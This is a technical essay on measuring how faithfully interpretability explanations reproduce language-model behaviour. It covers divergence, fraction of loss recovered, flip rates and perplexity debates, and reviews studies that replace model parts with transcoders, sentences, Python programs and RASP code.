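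The formula weights each token by the original model's probability, so a disagreement about an unlikely token adds little to the divergence. If the original model gives a harmful instruction a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the explained model gives it 1 in 100,000, this hundredfold error contributes less than 0.005 nats. The divergence can also be small when an explanation gives probability to tokens the original model would almost never produce. If an explanation matches the model perfectly except that it moves 2% of its probability onto nonsense words, the divergence is $-\ln 0.98$, about 0.02 nats, which looks excellent. Yet text generated from this explanation would contain a nonsense word about once every 50 tokens. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the formula penalizes this second fault heavily, and reporting both directions takes almost no extra work.

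It also matters which distributions a paper compares, because a close match at an internal step does not guarantee a close match at the output. To find heads whose attention weights could be held constant, Li and colleagues tried scoring each head by the KL divergence between its attention weights and their average. In every setting they compared, choosing heads by this score raised perplexity more than choosing them by simple variance.

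### The baseline sets the percentage

Nobody can tell from a rise of 0.30 nats alone whether an explanation is any good. As with the neuron for quotation marks, it depends on how much there was to lose. The fraction of loss recovered builds this comparison into the score:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the original model scores 1, or 100%.

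In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.19 nats, which rises to 3.49 when a researcher replaces one of its MLPs with an explanation. The table gives the fraction recovered against four baselines.

| Baseline | Its loss (nats) | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's output fixed at its average | 3.45 | −15% |
| The MLP's output set to zero | 3.59 | 25% |
| Word frequencies only | 7.50 | 93% |
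| Equal probability for all 50,000 tokens | 10.82 | 96% |

With the zero-ablated model as the baseline, the score is $(3.59 - 3.49)/(3.59 - 3.19) = 0.10/0.40$, or 25%. With word frequencies as the baseline, it is $4.01/4.31$, or 93%. The explanation and the model are the same in every row. The 93% is especially misleading because deleting the MLP would score 91% against the same baseline, so nearly all of the score comes from parts of the network that nobody has explained.

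For an explanation of one part, the baseline should be the model without that part, and the tester should try mean ablation as well as zero ablation. A word-frequency baseline makes more sense for an explanation of the whole model, where no unexplained network remains to contribute to the predictions. Even there it is a weak baseline, and better ones are easy to build from n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. The program looks up the last few tokens in the training data and predicts whatever followed them most often. Timothy Nguyen, in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), found that such rules agreed with a transformer's top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. Those figures are optimistic, because Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule for each context by comparing the rules with the model's own prediction. They still show how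 much agreement is possible without knowing anything about the inside of the network. If a proposed account of a whole model matches its top choice 70% of the time, the tester should first check how often a table of n-grams does.

The fraction becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. If ablating a head raises the loss by only 0.002 nats, a measurement error of 0.001 nats moves the score by 50 percentage points. For parts with such small effects, raw losses are less misleading than a percentage.

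### How much training the loss is worth

Even a fraction with a sensible baseline leaves the reader guessing how serious the missing part is. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues proposed converting the loss into training. The tester looks for a weaker model with the same loss as the explained one, and reports how much less computation that model took to train. If $L(C)$ is the loss that a developer can reach with an amount of computation $C$, the tester solves

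$$L(C^*) = L_{\text{expl}}$$

for $C^*$ and reports $C^*/C_{\text{orig}}$.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. Measured against zero ablation, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. Setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Converting the loss to equivalent training computation better shows how much the remaining 1.8% matters, because much of the performance developers pay for comes from reducing the loss by the last few hundredths of a nat.

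This conversion depends on how steeply the loss falls as training grows. In an invented case where ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, a rise of 0.30 nats leaves the explained model equivalent to one trained with

$$10^{-0.30/0.2} \approx 3\%$$

of the computation. If ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 0.4 nats, the same rise leaves 18%. The curve flattens as models grow, so an explanation of a large model will tend to look worse on this measure than an explanation of a small one with the same rise in loss.

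Few researchers outside the large companies can train a series of models to draw the curve, so some use checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this with Pythia 160M, a small open model with published checkpoints. They found that replacing one MLP with a transcoder, before adding any explanation in words, raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. They could not be more precise because, on their prompts, the loss did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because developers usually reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, and a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through has not had this benefit.

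A model with a badly explained part can have the same average loss as an undertrained model but different weaknesses, so "25% of the data" does not mean "25% understood". The undertrained model is a little worse at many things, while the model with the badly explained part may be normal at most things and very bad at one.

In later benchmarks, researchers responded to this partly by adding tests that do not depend on loss. SAEBench (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Alongside reconstruction and loss, these include whether single units pick out known concepts, whether a person or program can describe the units, and whether editing them changes one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably bring better scores on the practical ones. One design, the Matryoshka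 autoencoder, was much better at separating concepts but did slightly worse on the usual measures, so a developer choosing by lost performance alone would have rejected it.

### Right answers and changed answers

Users care more about whether a model answers correctly than about nats per token. Task accuracy is the share of $M$ test questions that a model gets right:

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_j = a_j],$$

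where $\hat{a}_j$ is the model's answer to question $j$, $a_j$ is the correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The drop from the original model's accuracy to the explained model's is easy to interpret, provided that the reader knows what guessing would score. A fall from 70% to 40% on questions with four options has wiped out two thirds of the model's advantage over chance.

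Accuracy can reveal damage that barely changes the loss, and the loss can reveal damage that barely changes accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of transformers, if the model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it gets wrong. For example, if a model gives probability 0.999 to each of 999 correct tokens and 0.01 to the last one, which is the answer to a sum, it gets the sum wrong, but its perplexity over the passage is about 1.006, which is nearly perfect.

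The same work finds that the more accurate of two models can have higher perplexity if it is also more confident, unless it is accurate enough to offset the larger penalty for its mistakes. For example, on questions with two options, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 nats, because each mistake adds much more to the loss. An explanation could fail in the same way, by making the right choices with badly calibrated probabilities, and rescaling its outputs might then remove most of the added loss.

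Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers. Suppose the original model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The explained model also gets 70 right, but it fails on 12 that the original answered correctly and succeeds on 12 that the original got wrong. Accuracy is the same, but 24 answers have changed between right and wrong. For two models that each score 70 out of 100, the number of such changes can be anywhere from 0 to 60, and the models can also give different wrong answers to the same question.

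In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found many such flips in language models that had been compressed to save memory, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually defend compression by showing that accuracy on standard tests barely changes. Accuracy barely changed in these models because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The compressed models were noticeably worse than the originals at open-ended writing. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of flips and the KL divergence, which tended to rise and fall together in their experiments.

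A compressed model, like an explanation, is an approximate stand-in for an original model. Flips matter more for explanations in one respect. A company that compresses a model may be content if the new mistakes are no worse than the old ones, but someone who claims to know how the model reaches its answers has to reproduce the original's mistakes too. This is why Tey and Jiang compared their house-buying program with Gemini's answers and not with a correct list of houses to buy. Their 87% agreement means that 13% of the answers changed.

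### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In late 2026 AI companies argued publicly about how well a model's loss indicates what it can do. The argument began on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki also published figures for OpenAI's models.

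*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, an explanation that raised perplexity on this code by 16% would lose about one year of progress at the later rate, or nearly seven years at the earlier one. Training-equivalents have the same weakness, since the result depends on which stretch of the curve the tester uses for the conversion.

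Critics quickly pointed out that the figures for a long period do not match what users saw. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Pachocki's measure applies to the model after pretraining, when it has only been trained to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

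Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports another of Kaplan's examples, GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's other two objections are that a company could make its loss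 look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much capability can change in open-weight reasoning models while perplexity stays the same. Among models with the same perplexity before reinforcement learning, capability scores rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for leading companies' closed models.

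None of these critics thinks perplexity is worthless. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list faults in the proposal but support it as one part of a larger set of limits. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged four problems: companies are hard to compare, perplexity is only loosely connected to tests that people can act on, some progress happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

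Comparing different companies' models is difficult partly because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 750 nats on the same passage. One divides it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, and the other divides it into 200 and has a loss of 3.75. Their perplexities are 20 and 43, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the discrepancy. The problem doesn't arise in a replacement test, because the original and explained models use the same tokens and run on the same text.

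The objection about reinforcement learning does apply here. Someone could explain a model such as o3 well enough to match its predictions on web pages without explaining the skills that separate it from GPT-4o. For a model like this, the tester should also measure the KL divergence on solutions the original model writes, and have the explained model attempt the same problems.

### What to report

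A report should give the losses of the original model, the explained model and each baseline before it gives any percentage. From these losses, readers can calculate most of the measures above, including the rise in perplexity and the fraction recovered, or switch to a baseline they trust more. KL divergence and the share of changed answers depend on individual predictions, so the researcher has to calculate them while running the test. Some researchers fix the permitted loss in advance and shrink a circuit until it only just meets that limit. Their reports should state the limit and who chose it.

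The report should also identify the text, such as held-out text from the Pile, and the token positions scored. Paulo and Belrose scored only the last token of each chunk, where the model has the most context. Scoring every position would give a different loss for the same model. Separate results for novels, code and other kinds of text would have revealed the neuron that behaves differently in fiction and in code.

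An average loss should be reported with its uncertainty. In Paulo and Belrose's test, the original model's loss was 3.19 nats, give or take 0.09. If they had measured the explained model on different prompts, this uncertainty could have hidden a rise of 0.05 nats. Running both models on the same prompts and taking the difference for each prompt removes most of the noise, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. They calculated an error bar for the result by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the prompts.

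They reported the median difference because a few prompts had far larger changes than the rest. The median describes a typical prompt reasonably well, but it can hide the cases a safety researcher is looking for. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 nats on 98 prompts out of 100 and by 10 nats on the other two. The median rise is 0.01 nats and the mean is 0.21. The median might be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the part works, but someone deciding whether to trust the explanation needs both numbers and then needs to read the two prompts with the large rises.

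## What has happened when parts of models were replaced by text or code

Most replacement tests replace one network with another, such as an MLP with a transcoder. In 2025 and 2026, a few groups instead replaced parts of working models with sentences or programs that a person can read. They replaced different parts of different models and measured the damage in different ways, so their headline figures are hard to compare without knowing each group's method and control.

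### Sentences for the units of one layer

Paulo and Belrose tried to rewrite the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M in English. They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 units, 32 of which are active at any token. They added a skip connection, a table of weights that carries the input straight to the output, to improve the fit. For each unit, a language model read passages in which the unit was active and wrote one sentence about what they had in common.

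In the replacement test, Llama 3 8B read a prompt and a unit's sentence, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the prompt's last token fitted the sentence. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each, and rescaled the result into a predicted activation. They kept the 32 highest predictions, passed them through the transcoder's own output weights and ran the rest of Pythia as usual. Testing 10,000 prompts took about 327 million ratings. The sentences were used only to predict which units were active and how strongly. The transcoder's learned weights still determined each active unit's effect, and the skip connection needed no explanation.

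With sentences for all the units, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data, compared with 25% for the transcoder alone. Setting the MLP's output to zero increased the loss about as much as using the sentences did. Paulo and Belrose describe this control both as silencing every unit and as deleting the layer, which are slightly different because the skip connection still works when the units are silenced. They got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

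"10 to 15% of the data" probably sounds worse than it is. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the same model's loss on another sample of text fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, only 7% of the way through training. By 10%, the model has already done most of its learning, at least as measured by loss. The comparison with deletion is more damaging, because it means that 32,768 sentences preserved almost nothing of what the layer does.

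Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the units and left the others with their real activations. When they started with the units whose sentences had scored best in a separate test, the loss was slightly lower than if they had silenced those units. When they picked units at random, the loss was higher than if they had silenced them.

They blame the sentences' low specificity, which is the share of inactive units that the predictor correctly calls inactive. At any token 32,736 units are inactive, so a predictor with 99% specificity would wrongly activate

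$$0.01 \times 32{,}736 \approx 327$$

units, about ten times as many as should be active. The table shows what happens at other levels, on the generous assumption that the predictor also finds all 32 units that really are active.

| Specificity | Units wrongly activated | Share of activated units that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

The sentences achieved about 80%. Keeping only the 32 highest predictions limits the number of mistakes but doesn't help much if the wrong units get ratings as high as the right ones. The separate test of the sentences used 100 passages where the unit was active and 100 where it was not. A sentence can do well on a balanced test like this and still be useless when the average unit is active on one token in 1,024.

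Llama's ratings were also far too high overall, and the rescaling step, called quantile normalisation, was meant to correct this. For each unit, it keeps the ranking of the predictions but replaces each value with the real activation of the same rank. If a unit is really active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. Without this step, the loss was close to that of a model that had barely begun training, and Paulo and Belrose could not replace even 20% of the units without serious damage. The step removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

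The normalisation needs a good estimate of how each unit's predictions are distributed, and the average unit is active on only about ten of the 10,000 prompts. Results were much worse with 1,000 prompts. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the predictions to the distribution of real activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model finally did better than deletion. They expect that 100,000 prompts would have given a similar result without using the real activations, but they lacked the resources to collect that many ratings. The better result is a best case until someone runs that test, because it uses information from the activations that the sentences are supposed to predict.

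A newer method generates a separate text description for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained pairs of language models called natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns a vector into text and the other produces an approximation of the vector from that text alone. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's version explained 75% of the variance in the vectors, and a smaller replication on the open model Qwen explained 70%. Always guessing the average vector would score 0%. These figures measure how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals, not how much the model's loss rises when the rebuilt vectors replace them.

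The text also has to come from the real activation, so it describes what the model has computed but does not replace the computation. Good reconstruction doesn't require a good description, because the first model could repeat the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind an answer to a maths problem. Many descriptions also contained false claims about the text. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training reduced the false ones, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

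### Programs for attention patterns

A program outputs exact numbers, so nobody has to guess how strongly "fits the description" should count. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python programs for the attention heads of BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters.

The programs replaced only a head's attention pattern, the table of how strongly each token attends to every token available to it. In the small GPT-2, a head has about 197,000 weights, and half of them compute the pattern. Hayes and colleagues left the other half unchanged. Those weights determine what information the head takes from a token and what it adds to the running total.

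The researchers ran each model on TinyStories, recorded its attention patterns, and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the patterns for one head at a time. Claude had to write a function that takes a sentence and returns the head's full table of attention weights between tokens. Claude then saw where its program had done best and worst and could revise it once. Some heads are easy to describe this way. In one example from the first layer of GPT-2, nearly every token in the sentence puts at least 97% of its weight on itself. The whole library of programs cost about $150 to produce.

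To measure how well a program fits a head, they used intersection over union, an overlap score. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ really puts on token $j$ and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's version,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a token's actual weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller values in each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 0.54. Each token's weights add up to one in both tables, so a score of 0.70 means that the tables match on a larger share of the weight, about 82%.

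For each head, Hayes and colleagues then used the best-fitting program in the library, whichever head Claude had written it for. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, that program had been written for a different head. Searching the whole library raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for TinyLlama, so much of the fit came from the search and not from Claude's analysis of that particular head.

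Those averages come from the appendix. The main text gives 0.69 and 0.74 for what seems to be the same quantity, with no explanation of the difference. The size of the library is also unclear: it is fewer than 1,000 programs in the abstract but 1,664 in the methods section, one for every head in the four models. Many of the programs may never be the best fit for any head, but Hayes and colleagues don't say so. Measuring the size of the explanation would require knowing how many programs it includes.

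For the replacement test, they inserted the programs' tables into the three models other than BERT, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap scores. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by "as low as" 16% on average, or about 0.15 nats. It is unclear whether 16% is the average for the three models or the best of them. They measured the increase on TinyStories, the collection that Claude's summaries came from, so the result shows little about how the programs would do on more varied text.

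They ran two controls, replacing heads in the same order. In one, each head got a program from the wrong category, such as one that follows grammatical links instead of one that looks at the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced, which shows that the choice of program matters. But this control is easy to beat, because a head that normally does very little can do a lot of harm when a program makes it copy information from the wrong places. The categories also failed a check of whether their typical patterns clearly differed.

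The other control, which set each head's contribution to zero, is more informative. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs did less damage than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed, when the programs began to do less damage.

Hayes and colleagues think this is because many of the best-fitting heads are attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to a head, most of the weight usually goes to the first token, where the head picks up little that affects the output. A one-line program can match this pattern almost perfectly, so these heads, which matter least, get high overlap scores and are replaced first. Li, Tai and colleagues' work on fixed attention is consistent with this. A quarter of the heads in their models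 could use attention patterns that didn't depend on the text, with almost no loss of performance once the rest of the network had adjusted.

The same problem affects the result on question answering. Hayes and colleagues report that they could replace 30 to 40% of heads without significantly lowering scores on six multiple-choice tests, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same scores until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the tests could easily have missed what those heads contribute. The gap in perplexity between replacement and deletion in GPT-2 and Llama is stronger evidence for the programs.

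### Small transformers as whole programs

Both of those experiments left most of the model unchanged and used explanations guessed from examples. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) started from the weights and translated entire models. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In the version designed for the paper, "select" scores earlier positions, "aggregate" takes a weighted average over them, an element-wise operation replaces an MLP, and "project" turns the results into scores for the next token.

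A program in this language can provably reproduce a transformer like GPT-2 exactly, if the rescaling before each attention step and MLP can be replaced with a fixed linear formula. But the program needs separate lines for every route information can take through the network. A model with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines.

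In the second stage, an optimiser removes lines from the program while trying to keep the KL divergence from the original model low. The method then replaces the remaining tables of numbers, where it can, with ready-made operations such as "find the same token" or "look one position back". Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if it matches the original model on at least 90% of inputs, and choose the shortest one that does. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every scored position, which is a stricter test than average agreement per token.

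Each model was trained on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested on inputs of up to 150. One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. Both the 56-line program and the one with 16 million lines shrank to three lines. The first line averages all the characters so far equally, which gives the frequency of each. The second uses these frequencies as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. For the string "b a b c b", the frequencies are 0.6 for b and 0.2 each for a and c, so the answer is b.

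The programs for some other tasks are nearly as easy to follow. To copy a string in which no character repeats, the model marks each position with the character before it, then finds the position marked with the current character and outputs the character there, which is how an induction head works. To sort a list of numbers, it repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. For nested brackets up to four deep, it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far and allows the string to end only when they are equal.

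Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had a model that worked on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues extracted a program for each of the eight. They failed on the other three: parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated characters. They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Models for 14 of these worked on longer inputs, and the method succeeded on nine. Across the models where it succeeded, the final programs matched the original model on an average of 95% of inputs.

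Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on parity and addition to the models themselves, which probably rely on tangled rules of thumb and contain no short program to extract. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain every failure. Extraction also failed on five formal languages whose models scored 100% even on the longest inputs. In those cases the rescaling did something that a fixed formula couldn't reproduce. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not three. Huang and colleagues also took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but not on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. This worked for three. The other three gave the right answers by some method that the programs couldn't express briefly.

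Whether a program could be extracted also depended on chance in training. The team trained ten copies of a model from different random starting points, and could extract a program from all ten for sorting but from only one for counting upwards. A short program may still take some work to read, because ready-made operations replaced only 34% of the "select" steps and 19% of the MLP steps. The rest remained as tables or functions that a person has to inspect.

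These programs are the closest examples in this section to what Bushnaq wants, which is code that does what the model does, but the models only sort, count and copy. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data is so varied. They hope that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a reason to look for them.

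### Features for every MLP in a language model

Anthropic replaced far more of a real language model, but with a less readable kind of explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention heads unchanged. Each of the transcoder's units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

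The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Replacing each MLP with a separate transcoder gave lower agreement. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model's top choice was correct but had a probability below 80%, to remove "boring" tokens. Barez and colleagues omit this selection when they restate the 50%, which changes the figure's meaning. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, since much of it is easy to predict. The 50% therefore doesn't show that the features do worse than the n-gram rules that agreed with a transformer on 68% of Wikipedia tokens.

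Errors also build up from layer to layer, because each set of features receives activations that the earlier replacements have altered. *ReSAE* (2026) shows this on a smaller scale, with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. When each autoencoder received clean activations from the original model, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 at best. The loss was higher when each one received activations altered by the previous autoencoders.

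To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". They first run the original model and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the features' reconstruction of it. They then hold the patterns and factors fixed and add the differences back in as error terms. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* notes that adding these terms preserves the original MLP outputs. The local model therefore matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would make up the difference however bad the features were.

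Researchers can test how much the error terms contribute to a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the predicted token, and calculate two scores from it. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the prediction that travels through features without passing through an error term. The completeness score is the share of each feature's direct input that comes from sources other than error terms, averaged with more weight on important features. The replacement score is usually lower because a single error term excludes the whole path. For example, if 90% of the input at each of five steps comes from sources other than error terms, only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence reaches the prediction without passing through an error term.

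On one example prompt, the cross-layer features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, against 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders. Later work has improved the tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for a new design, averaged over 100 prompts, against 0.577 and 0.894 for separate transcoders. The scores depend on the model and the prompts, so comparisons between studies are not very informative.

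Averages like these can hide prompts on which the explanation explains almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. Safety researchers most want to understand unusual inputs like this one.

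Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model looked back at that word, which is the interesting part. The team also changed features in both the local and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

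Features can even give perfect outputs by the wrong steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a tiny hand-built network that first checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs differ, then combines the two answers. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output on the 16 training inputs but skipped the second step, because its early features could write the final answer directly. It had behavioural faithfulness on those inputs but not explanatory faithfulness. One commenter suggested testing it on other inputs, where it might fail.

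The 50% agreement also came from the features' real activations rather than from activations predicted using the labels people give the features. Ameisen and colleagues say these labels are usually much too coarse to predict activations. Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that running the model from the labels alone would reduce performance a good deal more.

### The results side by side

The performance losses in the table are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last column gives a better idea of how much each explanation contributed.

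| Study | Part replaced | Form of explanation | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, first stage | One MLP of Pythia 160M | Transcoder with 32,768 units, without descriptions | Same loss as training on 25% of the data | Deleting the MLP: about the same as 10–15% of the data |
| Paulo and Belrose, second stage | The activations of those units | One sentence per unit | Same loss as training on 10–15% of the data | Deleting the MLP: about the same |
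| Hayes and colleagues | Attention patterns of 25% of heads in three models | Python programs | Perplexity up by as little as 16% | Deleting the same heads: worse in GPT-2 and Llama, about the same in TinyLlama |
| Huang and colleagues | Whole small transformers, each trained on one task | RASP programs, some only three lines long | Different output on about 5% of inputs, where the method worked | Models that failed on longer inputs: no program reached 90% agreement |
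| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs of an 18-layer language model | 10 million features, using their real activations | Different top token on 50% of selected prompts | A separate transcoder for each layer: lower agreement |

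## Measuring how large an explanation is

The explanations in that table consist of sentences, Python programs, lines of RASP and features, so it is hard to tell which is the smallest. Comparing the sizes of such explanations, or setting a size limit in advance, requires choosing a unit, but with every common unit, an explanation can measure as small and still help nobody.

### Lines and operations

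Lines of code are the natural unit for Bushnaq's sketch in Python. The number of lines roughly tracks how much a person has to read if each line does one ordinary thing. It stops doing so once somebody has a reason to keep the number low, because Python lets a programmer put a table of any length on one line. All 21 million weights of the TinyStories model would fit on a single line, with a few more lines to run them. Names can mislead too. If the programmer split the weights into blocks named `story_grammar` and `character_memory`, the program would look like an account of storytelling but contain only the original numbers.

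Counting characters instead of lines removes the advantage of packing more into each line. Compressing the text and counting the remaining bytes also keeps long, helpful names from adding much more to the measured size than short ones. Neither method measures whether a name accurately describes the role of the numbers it labels.

Another option is to count the operations needed to run the explanation, which measures how much work a person would have to do to follow it by hand. The small GPT-2 performs about two operations per weight for each token, or roughly 248 million. A program that looks up the last token in a table of likely successors needs only a few operations, but its table has room for 2.5 billion entries. An explanation with a low operation count can therefore still be enormous. Counting lines of code doesn't capture the amount of computation, since a two-line program can contain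 a loop that runs for a year.

### Nodes, edges and features

Researchers usually describe the size of a circuit by its nodes and edges. According to Barez and colleagues, a node can be anything from a whole attention layer or MLP to a single feature, so the count depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If each attention layer and each MLP is one node, the small GPT-2 has 24 nodes. Each node can receive the output of every earlier one, which makes 276 edges. With a separate node for each attention head, the same network has 156 nodes and 11,298 edges. If each MLP is also split into its neurons, it has 37,008 nodes. Leaving the MLPs whole gives a small circuit, but each MLP node in it stands for about 4.7 million weights. Node counts are therefore comparable only between circuits drawn at the same level of detail.

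A graph may also leave out information needed to run it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, of which the model needs only a few for any one input. They then graphed how the pieces influence one another. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone, because it shows how strongly one piece affected another but not the function that connects them.

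For features, papers often emphasise the number active at once, which is much smaller than the total. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder had 32 active units per token, which sounds manageable. But just specifying which 32 of the 32,768 units are active takes

$$\log_2\binom{32{,}768}{32} \approx 362 \text{ bits}$$

per token, before giving the strength of each one. The reader also needs the list of descriptions. At 80 characters per sentence, it would take up 2.6 megabytes.

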